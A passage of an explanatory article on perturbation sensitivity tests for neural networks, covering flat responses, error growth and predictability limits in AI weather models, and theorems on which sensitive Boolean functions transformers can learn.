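# Input-perturbation sensitivity tests for neural networks and what a flat response shows

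## What a perturbation test measures and what a flat response can mean

An input-perturbation sensitivity test measures how strongly a neural network's output depends on its input. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights), and training adjusts them until its outputs match a large set of examples. To test a trained network, a researcher changes the input by a known amount, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. The change to the input is called the perturbation, and its magnitude is the perturbation size.

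A flat response, in which the output barely changes, can be desirable in one network and may be a defect in another. Someone building an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, wants its answer to stay the same when faint noise is added to a picture. A meteorologist expects the atmosphere to amplify small disturbances and wants an AI weather model to do the same.

### How the test works

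The test starts from a baseline input x. An input is whatever list of numbers the network takes in: the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say, or the temperature, wind and pressure at each point of a global grid. The researcher picks a direction v, which fixes which of those numbers change and in what proportion, and a size ε, and then runs the network f on both x and x + εv. The two outputs are usually long lists too, so the researcher needs a rule that turns the differences between them into a single magnitude. Such a rule is a norm, and the most common one is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Dividing by the perturbation size gives the response per unit of perturbation:

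D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, computed this quantity for two large language models. For a smooth function, the quantity approaches a slope as ε shrinks. This slope is the ordinary derivative when there is one input and one output, and comes from the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input, when there are many of each.

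The Jacobian of a large network is too big to inspect entry by entry, so *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) condenses it into one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a perturbation test adds tiny random noise of variance s² to every input, the expected squared change in the output is about s² times the square of this number.

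The approximation holds only near the chosen baseline and only while the perturbation is small enough that the function is nearly linear. Novak and colleagues found that trained classifiers were much more stable close to their training images than away from them, so an unusual baseline can give an unrepresentative result. To check the size limit, a tester can repeat the measurement with perturbations ranging from tiny to large and plot the response against perturbation size.

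A typical AI weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead. Longer forecasts use an autoregressive rollout, in which the network repeatedly takes its own output as its next input, so a small initial difference passes through the network many times. Testers usually run more than two forecasts from slightly different inputs. Such a set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and testers measure the variance among its members, called the ensemble spread, instead of the difference between two outputs.

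In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, published in June 2026, Selz and Craig carried out the whole procedure. Their baseline was the European weather centre's estimate of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. They perturbed it with five samples of the centre's own uncertainty about that estimate, scaled down to 0.1% of their normal size, and later repeated the runs at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100%. They ran each forecast for 45 days and recorded the variance of the winds at roughly the height where airliners fly. For comparison with the AI models, they put ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of atmospheric motion, through the same steps.

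A word cannot be changed by 0.1%, so testers of language models can perturb embeddings instead. The model first replaces each token (a word or part of one) with a list of numbers, its embedding, and a tester can change those numbers by any amount. Most language models, and several weather models, are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer adds an update to every token's list, and a mechanism called attention makes each token's update depend on the other tokens. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the stack as a map applied repeatedly, with the layer number as time. On that view, a perturbation to the embeddings can grow or die out from layer to layer, as a disturbance can over the days of a weather forecast. Language models also generate text autoregressively, adding each new token to the input for the next one.

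Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Adding 0.00000001 to 1 in that format gives exactly 1, so a perturbation can be lost to rounding before the network processes it.

### Two meanings of "flat"

In ordinary use, a flat response is an output that stays nearly the same as the input changes. Work on weather and chaos also applies the idea to an error growth rate that stays the same as the perturbation shrinks.

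Suppose errors in a system double every day, whatever their size. After ten days, an error of one part in a hundred thousand and an error of one part in a billion have both grown about a thousandfold. A plot of growth rate against initial size is flat, yet the system is extremely sensitive to its starting point and is chaotic in the textbook sense. Edward Lorenz's three equations of 1963, the standard example of chaos, behave this way while the errors are small.

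In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that in the AI weather models they trained on daily data, the ensemble spread grew exponentially at a rate that did not depend on the perturbation size. The growth curves closely resembled those from Lorenz's 1963 equations. The models were still chaotic, but they lacked the butterfly effect in its stricter sense, in which errors grow faster as the initial error shrinks. Their forecasts still responded to changes in the starting conditions, so the output was not flat, though a reader could easily assume otherwise on hearing that a weather model "misses the butterfly effect."

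### Three explanations for a flat result

A flat output may be correct. If the right answer does not depend on the change, the network should not respond to it, as is normally the case when a photograph has a little noise. Novak and colleagues surveyed thousands of networks on four image datasets and found that those with smaller Jacobians tended to do better on images they had not seen. They attributed this to a property of natural images and warned against applying the finding to tasks where that property may not hold, such as weather forecasting.

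Alternatively, a flat response can mean that the network fails to reproduce a dependence the real system has, which is a missing sensitivity. This can happen when the training data no longer contain the dependence. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining, which removes small or fast scales, or whole variables, from the training data. Such data can cause a constant growth rate as well as an unchanging output.

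A flat response can also mean that the output changed, or would have changed, but the measurement hid it. Rounding can hide small changes. Islam and colleagues found ranges of tiny perturbations over which a language model's final internal state stayed identical to the last bit. Reading only the top answer can hide larger changes. If a classifier's confidence in "cat" falls from 99% to 51%, its top answer is still "cat", and a tester who records only the label will report no change. Recording the margin between the two leading answers as well would show the drop.

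In long forecasts, a flat response can come from saturation. Two forecasts drift apart until they are no more alike than two randomly chosen days of the same season, and then the difference stops growing. A tester who measures the spread only after that point will get about the same result for every perturbation size. Selz and Craig avoided this by timing how long the spread took to reach a quarter of its saturation level. For classifiers, the claim that no small change can alter the answer usually rests on a search that found no harmful changes. That search may have failed because the network's gradients were a poor guide to them, a problem called gradient masking.

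A perturbation test can also show sensitivity that the model doesn't have. Two of the AI weather models that Selz and Craig tested showed fast early error growth on graphics processors but not on ordinary processors, because the growth came from numerical noise.

### Why the test needs a reference

Even when better measurement rules out hidden changes, it can't show whether a flat response is right. One case shows this unusually clearly, because a mathematical proof established that the response was flat.

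Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define two ways a classifier can fail near a correctly classified image. It can change its answer when the true label has stayed the same, or keep its answer when the true label has changed. The true label comes from an "oracle", in practice a group of people looking at the image. They then examined a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, a mathematical certificate guaranteed that the classifier would keep giving the correct original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. The classifier agreed with the human labellers on 12% of the edited images.

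The proof was valid, so the flat response was real and did not come from a failed search or rounding. On those images, however, the network's response should have changed. Finding this out required human labels, which further testing of the network alone could not have supplied.

The tester needs a reference sensitivity, which is how strongly the correct output depends on the input. It can come from known equations, a trusted simulator or human judgement. Equations give a definite answer for a toy system, and people agree about most handwritten digits. A simulator of the atmosphere is less reliable because it has errors of its own, and at least one group thinks the accepted view of atmospheric error growth is mistaken.

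In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to make its forecasts for 2020 as good as possible. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days, past the usual estimated limit of about two weeks. If the atmosphere is that predictable, the muted response of AI models to tiny perturbations might be correct and the simulators wrong. Selz and Craig cite this as an alternative view but side with the simulators, mainly because the AI results were physically inconsistent and disagreed with one another. Measuring GraphCast's response more precisely would not resolve this disagreement, which is about whether the simulators are the right reference.

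### A worked example

Suppose the true relation between x and y is y = x + 0.1 sin(100x), with the angle in radians. This is a straight line with a fine ripple that repeats about every 0.063 units of x. If someone averaged the training data over windows one ripple wide, the ripple would cancel, and a model fitted to the smoothed data would learn y = x. By the usual standard this is a good model, since it is never wrong by more than 0.1 at any x.

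Starting from x = 0, a perturbation test gives these results:

| Step in x | Change in the truth | Change in the model | Truth divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.01 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

A tester who tries only the step of 1 finds a discrepancy of about 5% and passes the model. At a step of 0.001, the same model understates the response by a factor of 11. At 0.1, it overstates the response by a factor of about two because that step ends on a low part of the ripple, so testing only at 0.1 would mislead the tester in the opposite direction.

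The table reflects a difference in slope. The true function's slope is 1 + 10 cos(100x), which equals 11 at x = 0, while the model's slope is 1 everywhere. The choice of baseline therefore matters too, because near x = 0.0157 the cosine passes through zero and the two slopes agree. A tester who started there would find nothing wrong at very small steps.

The model's response per unit of perturbation is exactly 1 at every size. It would also be exactly 1 if the true function were y = x and the model were perfect, so the model's column of the table can't show whether the model is right without the column for the true function. The true function can also look flat if the arithmetic is too coarse. Around x = 1000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 doesn't change x, and the computed change in the rippled function would also be zero.

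Real networks can also match a system's values closely while getting its slopes wrong. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained a network on Lorenz's 1963 equations until its average relative error was below 5% on 8,000 test points. Long runs of the network still had the wrong statistics and the wrong Lyapunov exponents, which are the average exponential rates at which nearly identical states drift apart or come together. Training the same type of network to match the true Jacobian as well as the true values reduced the combined error in the exponents from 9.7 to 0.012.

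That remedy requires the true Jacobian, which is seldom available outside toy systems. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) worked from noisy data without it. Their conventionally trained network reproduced the system's velocities moderately well over most of its range but got the Jacobians completely wrong. The cause was noise in the data rather than smoothing, but the result also shows that a network can fit values without learning the correct derivatives. Their method trains the network on how clusters of neighbouring points spread and contract, and it improved the Jacobians considerably.

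Park and colleagues' network trained on values alone would probably have passed a simple perturbation test, despite its error. It had roughly the right exponent for the direction in which errors grow, about 0.9, but the wrong one for the direction in which they shrink, where the true exponent is about −14.5. The test follows the distance between two runs that start close together, and the growing part of that distance soon swamps the rest.

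## How the growth of an error depends on its size

For a simple chaotic system, the largest Lyapunov exponent (the one for the direction in which errors grow fastest) describes most of what a perturbation test should find. The atmosphere has many interacting scales of motion, and small errors appear to grow much faster than large ones, so a tester also needs to know how the growth rate changes with the size of the error. If the rate rises steeply enough as errors shrink, no improvement in the starting data can extend a forecast beyond a certain horizon.

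### Measuring the growth rate

Call the gap between two runs δ₀ at the start and δ(t) after a time t. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ = lim(t → ∞) lim(δ₀ → 0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀)

The order of the limits matters because shrinking the starting gap to zero first keeps the two runs close together over any finite time, so the gap never becomes comparable to the system's whole range of motion. Letting the time go to infinity then averages the growth over all the states the system visits. An exponent of 0.69 per day (the natural logarithm of 2) means errors double daily.

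A computer can't reach either limit, so testers stop after a fixed time and calculate (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀), the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. In a transformer the time has to be finite because, as Farid points out, the signal passes through only 6 to about 100 layers. The finite-time exponent varies with the starting state and the direction of the perturbation, so a single run can be misleading. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) averaged the exponents from 1,000 runs of a turbulence model. They averaged exponents rather than errors because the few fastest-growing runs would have dominated the mean error.

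Real forecast errors are seldom tiny. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Predictability in the large*, therefore defined a finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which measures growth at a stated error size. The tester picks a size δ, times how long the gap takes to grow from δ to rδ, where r is a modest factor such as 2, and repeats this over many runs. In the version that Valadão and colleagues use, the exponent is

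λ(δ) = ln r / (average time to grow from δ to rδ)

If errors of size 0.01 take six hours on average to double, the exponent at that size is 0.69 divided by a quarter of a day, or about 2.8 per day. For very small δ, this exponent agrees with the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. For larger errors, unlike the ordinary exponent, it can depend on the norm, so a tester comparing two models should use the same norm for both.

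### Prediction time with and without a limit

Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches a threshold D. If the error starts at d and grows at a constant rate L, it equals d·exp(Lt) after a time t. Setting this equal to D gives the prediction time:

T = ln(D/d) / L

Every tenfold cut in the initial error d adds the same amount, ln(10)/L, to the time T. Each cut is harder to achieve than the last, but T grows without bound as d shrinks.

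Now suppose that small errors grow proportionally faster, with the error δ obeying dδ/dt = A/δ for some constant A. The growth rate relative to the error's own size is A/δ², so an error one tenth as large grows a hundred times as fast. Multiplying both sides of the equation by δ shows that δ²/2 increases at the steady rate A. The time to get from d to D is therefore

T = (D² − d²) / (2A)

As d shrinks to zero, this approaches D²/(2A) and goes no higher. With D = 1, and A = 0.05 per day for the second law, the two laws give these results:

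| Initial error d | Prediction time if errors double daily | Prediction time if dδ/dt = 0.05/δ | Time for the first doubling if dδ/dt = 0.05/δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 days | 9.9 days | 7.2 hours |
| 0.01 | 6.6 days | 9.999 days | 4.3 minutes |
| 0.001 | 10.0 days | 9.99999 days | 2.6 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 days | 9.9999999 days | 0.03 seconds |

If the initial error is cut from 0.1 to 0.0001, it takes about ten days to grow back to 0.1 in the first system and 2.4 hours in the second. The error has to double about ten times in both systems. Each doubling takes a day in the first system, whereas in the second system the early ones take fractions of a second.

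When the initial error d is 0.1, the system with a hard limit on prediction time looks more predictable than the one whose errors grow at a constant rate. The order reverses only when d falls below about 0.001. On a plot of prediction time against the logarithm of d, constant-rate growth gives a straight line that keeps rising as d shrinks, while the system with the hard limit gives a curve that levels off.

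Both formulas are special cases of one integral, which Valadão and colleagues use to get a prediction time from any measured growth curve:

T = ∫ dδ / (δ λ(δ)), taken from d to D

The integral stays finite as d goes to zero whenever λ(δ) rises as some power of 1/δ, even a small one. The standard theory of turbulence predicts A/δ², but a limit exists without that exact law.

### Lorenz's two arguments

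The meteorologist Edward Lorenz produced the best-known example of each kind of growth. His 1963 system came from an earlier description of convection, the rising and sinking of heated fluid, as a sum of many wave patterns. According to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), Lorenz kept only three of these patterns, one for each of the system's equations. Such a system has a single characteristic time, so the growth rate stays constant until the errors are about as large as the motion itself. The system's exponent is about 0.9, so each tenfold cut in the initial error adds about 2.6 time units of prediction, with no finite limit on how far ahead prediction can reach.

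Six years later, Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed the stronger claim that some fluids obey deterministic equations but no observer could tell them apart from systems that involve chance. In these fluids, he argued, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a fixed time, and reducing the error does not lengthen that time.

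The argument starts from turbulence, in which large eddies break up into smaller ones. In the theory that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1941, the typical speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. The time it takes to turn over, its size divided by its speed, is then proportional to the size to the power 2/3. An eddy half as large turns over in 0.63 of the time. Suppose that an error which has scrambled all the eddies of one size needs about one turnover time to scramble eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies turn over in a time T₀, an error that starts at extremely small scales reaches them after

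T₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) ≈ 2.7 T₀

Observing eddies half as large as before adds one more term to the sum, and each new term is 37% smaller than the last. The total would therefore stay below 2.7 T₀ even if a forecaster knew everything above a microscopic scale perfectly. The factor of 2.7 is approximate, because the argument does not determine how many turnovers each step takes.

The same reasoning gives the law A/δ² for the growth rate of an error of size δ. An error that has scrambled eddies of a certain size is about as large as their typical speed, which is proportional to the cube root of their size. The eddies' turnover time is therefore proportional to δ², and the error's growth rate to 1/δ². The constant A is the rate, per unit of mass, at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones.

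Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argued from historical evidence that Lorenz had this finite limit in mind, and that the popular use of "butterfly effect" for any sensitive dependence misses the point. They called the stronger phenomenon the "real butterfly effect". *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* reports that Philip Merilees, who convened the conference session, supplied the butterfly title for Lorenz's talk while Lorenz was abroad, and that Lorenz himself had used the image of a sea gull.

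Small computer models reproduce the mechanism. In *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times*, Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues linked ten chaotic variables in a chain, with the fastest running 64 times as fast as the slowest. They perturbed only the fastest variable, by one part in a hundred million, and measured the error in the slowest. That error first grew exponentially at the fastest variable's rate. When the error in the fastest variable could grow no further, the next variable in the chain determined the growth rate, and so on up the chain. The resulting curve looked like a smooth power law but was a series of exponentials, each slower than the one before. A tester who measured only one stretch of the curve would see exponential growth at a single rate, as in ordinary chaos.

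Valadão and colleagues used a shell model, a simplified version of turbulence that has one velocity for each band of eddy sizes and does not represent where the eddies are. The finite-size exponent fell as one over the square of the error over the range of sizes where Kolmogorov's theory applies, at both viscosities they tried. Real turbulence is burstier than the theory assumes, but Aurell and colleagues showed mathematically in a 1996 paper that the square law still holds in the standard model of this burstiness.

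### What viscosity and molecular noise change

Lorenz's sum runs over ever smaller eddies, but eddies in real air have a minimum size, below which viscosity (internal friction) smooths the flow. Errors smaller than the typical speed of the smallest eddies grow at a constant rate again. The first formula then applies, so in principle a forecaster can extend the prediction time without limit.

This is useless in practice. The growth rate in the smooth range is roughly the square root of the Reynolds number, divided by T₀. The Reynolds number compares a flow's speed and size with its viscosity, and Valadão and colleagues put it at about a billion or more for a wind of 10 metres per second over a kilometre. Extending the forecast by one more T₀ would therefore mean dividing the initial error by a number with more than 13,000 digits. Long before the error was that small, it would be smaller than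 the random motion of air molecules, which no measurement can remove. When Valadão and colleagues started two runs from identical states but with different molecular noise, the difference between them still grew to the scale of the larger eddies, and it followed the same square law on the way.

A stricter version of the question is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have a finite limit without any added noise. Palmer, Döring and Seregin described this as open in 2014. As long as a solution stays smooth, it depends continuously on its starting state, so a close enough start keeps the error below any chosen threshold for any fixed time. A strict limit can therefore exist only if a solution stops being smooth.

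Continuous dependence is not guaranteed for some specially constructed flows, because their solutions blow up in finite time. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported in November that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had proved that some three-dimensional Navier-Stokes solutions do this with no outside force on the fluid. OpenAI had already proved the case with a smooth outside force, and Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, shortened the argument. These proofs don't establish that ordinary atmospheric flows behave this way, or that a blow-up produces the particular loss of predictability that Lorenz described.

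The strict question matters less for weather forecasting than it may seem. Palmer, Döring and Seregin claimed the effect only for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales where viscosity dominates. Someone running a perturbation test on a weather model would look for the effect in that range. Palmer and his colleagues also described the effect as intermittent, so a test on a single date could miss or exaggerate it.

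### Three stages of error growth in the atmosphere

Kolmogorov's eddies are an idealisation that leaves out clouds, rain and the planet's rotation. Selz and Craig rely on a more physical account that Zhang and colleagues put forward in 2007. In this account, tiny errors first grow in regions of convection, where moist air rises and its water vapour condenses, releasing heat. The errors grow extremely fast there, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two nearly identical simulations no longer match.

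Next, the disturbances spread from the clouds, partly as gravity waves, which are ripples in the air's density layers. As they spread, they adjust towards geostrophic balance, a state in which the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel. Large weather systems are close to this balance, so an error that has adjusted to it can shift the position or strength of a whole system. In the last stage, these balanced errors grow in scale until even planet-sized patterns differ, about two weeks after the start.

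The initial errors in today's operational forecasts are already large enough to start in the last stage. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that errors spreading up from small scales dominate only when the initial uncertainty falls to about 10% of its present size. Above that, errors already present in the large-scale flow grow directly and outweigh them. A test can therefore show whether a weather model has the butterfly effect only if the perturbations are much smaller than realistic errors, as they were in Selz and Craig's main runs.

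Most of the evidence for this account comes from pairs of nearly identical simulations, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly altered state. These simulations are fairly strong evidence that detailed physics-based models behave this way, but weaker evidence that the atmosphere does.

### What the 1969 argument needs, and what remains in dispute

Lorenz's limit exists only if small-scale errors spread to larger scales and errors double faster at smaller scales. The second condition depends on how a flow divides its energy among scales. Meteorologists describe this with an energy spectrum, in which the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) is proportional to k to some negative power. Kolmogorov's theory gives a power of −5/3, for which turnover times shrink towards small scales as described above. With a power of −3, eddies of every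 size have the same turnover time, so the sum becomes T₀ × (1 + 1 + 1 + …), which has no upper bound.

The main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model, explained in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a −5/3 spectrum at the scale of large weather systems, where both theory and observation favour −3. The paper also notes that the idea of a finite limit to predictability is widely accepted, although the model behind it is not. The measured spectrum is closer to −5/3 below a few hundred kilometres, so the argument is better supported for storms and fronts than for the largest patterns.

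The first condition is also disputed. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) used the equations of frictionless two-dimensional flow to argue that the full interaction among many scales can make large-scale motion more predictable, the opposite of Lorenz's picture. The result does not refute the three-stage account, because the real atmosphere is only roughly two-dimensional at large scales and the equations leave out heat release in clouds. It does show that having many scales is not enough to produce a finite limit.

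Researchers also disagree about practical importance. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined groups of simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggested that forecasts of such storms may often fail because of errors that were large-scale from the beginning. This is compatible with a finite limit, but it means that today's forecasts may provide little evidence of where the limit lies. Hassanzadeh and colleagues go further and call for researchers to revisit predictability theory in light of how well AI models forecast.

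*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) restated the case for a fixed horizon that holds however small the initial uncertainty is. In reply, *Butterfly effects* (Pielke, Shen and Zeng, 2024) argued that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction at such a small scale destroys the disturbance before it can grow.

Valadão and colleagues tested a version of this by perturbing their shell model only at scales below the smallest eddies. The perturbation first shrank, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. It reached its minimum after about eight or nine turnover times of the smallest eddies, then grew exponentially, as chaos theory predicts. So the flap would matter in a perfectly deterministic fluid, but in real air it could fade until it was indistinguishable from molecular noise. Perturbation tests in general can mislead if they end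 too early, since a tester who had stopped at the minimum here would have recorded a strongly damped response in a chaotic system.

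## Which sensitive functions transformers can represent

For functions of strings of 0s and 1s, unlike for the atmosphere, researchers can find the correct response by counting and can prove theorems about every network of a given design. Both theorems and experiments indicate that transformers are biased towards functions whose output rarely depends on any single bit.

### Counting the flips that matter

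A Boolean function takes a string of bits (0s and 1s) and returns a single bit. The smallest perturbation is to flip one bit of the string. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of single flips that change the output:

s(f, x) = number of positions i where f(x with bit i flipped) ≠ f(x)

The average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all strings x of a given length, and the minimum sensitivity is the lowest value of s(f, x) over those strings. At a string with sensitivity 0, the output is flat, meaning that flipping any one bit leaves it unchanged.

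Three functions recur in this research. Parity tells whether the number of 1s is odd or even, majority tells whether more than half the bits are 1, and FIRST copies the first bit. For three bits, their sensitivities are:

| String | Parity | Majority | FIRST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
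| Minimum | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Majority has sensitivity 2 at 001, where its value is 0. Flipping the first or second bit gives 101 or 011, which both have a majority of 1s, while flipping the third gives 000, which leaves the value at 0. For strings of 100 bits, the average sensitivity is 100 for parity, about 8 for majority and still 1 for FIRST. Majority's average grows only as the square root of the length n, because a single flip changes the majority only when the string has nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

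Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. With random, untrained weights, transformers tended to compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs. The researchers then trained both types on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until they made no errors. The transformers ended up much less sensitive. Since both types had fitted their training labels, the difference came from how they treated strings they had not seen.

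### What a transformer can compute at all

A network may respond too weakly because no choice of weights gives the right response, or because training fails to find weights that do. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for every input length. Attention in a single layer takes a weighted average over the string, and each bit adds its own term to that average. The answer then depends only on the signs of a fixed number of low-degree polynomials in the bits, and a known theorem limits how often flipping one bit can change such a sign. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer on strings of length n therefore grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound is high enough for majority but too low for parity, which has an average sensitivity of n.

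Two layers are enough to compute parity, although the known two-layer constructions use features that ordinary models lack. Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer version with standard attention. In outline, it counts the 1s, attends to the position whose number equals the count, and outputs whether that position is odd or even. For a string with 37 ones, it attends to position 37 and outputs "odd". Its positional encodings, which mark where each bit is in the string, include the tenth power of the position, which is 10²⁰ at position 100. Suitable weights therefore exist, but the construction does not show that training can find them.

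### Why sensitive functions need finely balanced weights

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explained the difficulty through the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the loss is pictured as the height of a landscape over all possible weights, a trained network sits at the bottom of a valley. In a steep valley, a small shift in the weights greatly increases the error. Hahn and Rofin measured steepness by the sharpness, which is the average of

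(output with shifted weights − original output)²

over all strings of length n and all directions in which the weights could shift by a fixed small distance.

Their theorem applies to transformers whose width d (the length of each token's list of numbers) is more than 12 times the number of layers L. Real models easily meet this condition: LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. If the outputs are +1 and −1, then for long strings

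sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − L·exp(−c·d)

where c is a positive constant, so the last term is negligible in a wide network. For parity the ratio is 1. A sharpness of 1 is what one would get if the shifted network returned 0, halfway between the two answers, for every string. For majority the ratio shrinks as 1/√n and for FIRST as 1/n, so the theorem does not require a steep valley for either.

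The order of the limits matters here, as it does for the Lyapunov exponent. The theorem first lets the strings grow without bound while the size of the shift stays fixed, and then shrinks the shift. Any shift, however small, makes a parity network fail on long enough strings, but at a fixed length a small enough shift may do little harm.

The proof starts from the fact that attention takes averages, in which one bit among n typically contributes about 1/n. A network in which every bit can decide the answer therefore has to magnify tiny differences. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides the numbers in each token's list by their standard deviation, which is tiny when the numbers are almost equal. Hahn and Rofin proved that the mean squared magnification, multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the weights, must be at least roughly the average sensitivity divided by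 √(n log n). For parity, this lower bound grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification.

When the layer magnifies differences strongly, almost any random shift in the weights reduces the network's sensitivity, because very few shifts would keep all the numbers in the list nearly equal. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.001, so the layer multiplies differences by 1,000. If a shift moves each number by about 0.02, the standard deviation rises to about 0.02 and the magnification falls to about 50.

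To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, FIRST and the mean of the bits, at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starting points for each. They measured sharpness by adding random noise to the weights. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and rose little. Hahn and Rofin discarded networks that had not learned their function, so the comparison covers only successful solutions. It also shows that training can find solutions for parity at these lengths. In 39 successful runs at length 25, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped.

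They also tested how transformers label strings left out of training. They drew random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had each network label all 1,024. The functions the networks learned were less sensitive than the originals, especially when there were few training strings. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings had flatter minima for the learned functions than for the originals, as the theory predicts.

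The theorem describes the loss landscape but not the path that training takes through it. It also covers only encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Most language models are decoders, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones. Hahn and Rofin left open whether decoders have the same limits.

### Strings on which no single flip matters

In June 2026, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, extended this work from the average to the whole distribution of sensitivities. They proved that if someone draws a transformer's weights at random from a bounded region, then with probability 1 the network has at least

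n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length n, where D is the width and L the number of layers. With a width of 65 and 4 layers, the exponent is 3. If 1,000 bits were long enough for the theorem to apply, there would be at least a billion such strings among the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible ones. That is a minute share, but parity and FIRST have no strings of sensitivity 0, so even one would rule them out. Majority has exponentially many and passes easily.

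The theorem assumes that one network of fixed width and depth handles strings of every length. It also requires the network's output to be above a fixed positive number for "1" and below the negative of that number for "0". Without this margin, a network could classify every string correctly even as its output approached zero on longer strings.

The theorem also assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation. Real software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the magnification. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with this constant, a fixed network cannot compute any non-constant function, even majority, with a fixed margin on long enough strings. This does not contradict the four-layer construction for parity, because the proof applies only to bounded positional encodings and the construction uses encodings that grow without limit.

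Some weights compute parity at all lengths, but in the paper's terms they have measure zero. They take up no volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area, so weights chosen at random have zero probability of being among them.

However, training does not choose weights at random. The correct slope for y = 2x is a single point, which also has measure zero, but training gets close enough. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that getting close is not enough for parity on long strings. Kövér and colleagues call functions such as parity provably unlearnable, but their proof is about random weights. They rely on their experiments, and on other work that links what a network learns to the volume of weights that fit the data, to extend the conclusion to trained networks.

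The researchers first measured the sensitivity of transformers with random weights on strings of 100 bits, using 500 networks for each of four ways of drawing the weights. Sensitivity was at or near 0 on the vast majority of strings. They then trained networks on 10,000 strings for each function. All the networks trained on FIRST or majority learned their function perfectly, with the correct sensitivity of 1 for FIRST and either 0 or about 50 for majority. Networks trained on parity became more sensitive on some strings but did not reach the correct value of 100 on every string.

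In theory, the theorem rules out FIRST for long enough strings, yet every network learned it at 100 bits. Since the theorem doesn't specify how long is long enough, nobody can use it to attribute a particular flat response in a working model to this limit. Finding one string of sensitivity 0 would also be weak evidence of a bias, because a Boolean function chosen at random has about a 63% chance of having at least one.

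These experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on bits. They do not show how a deployed language model reacts to an edited prompt, or whether its later layers are insensitive to small changes in its activations.

### Answering at once or in steps

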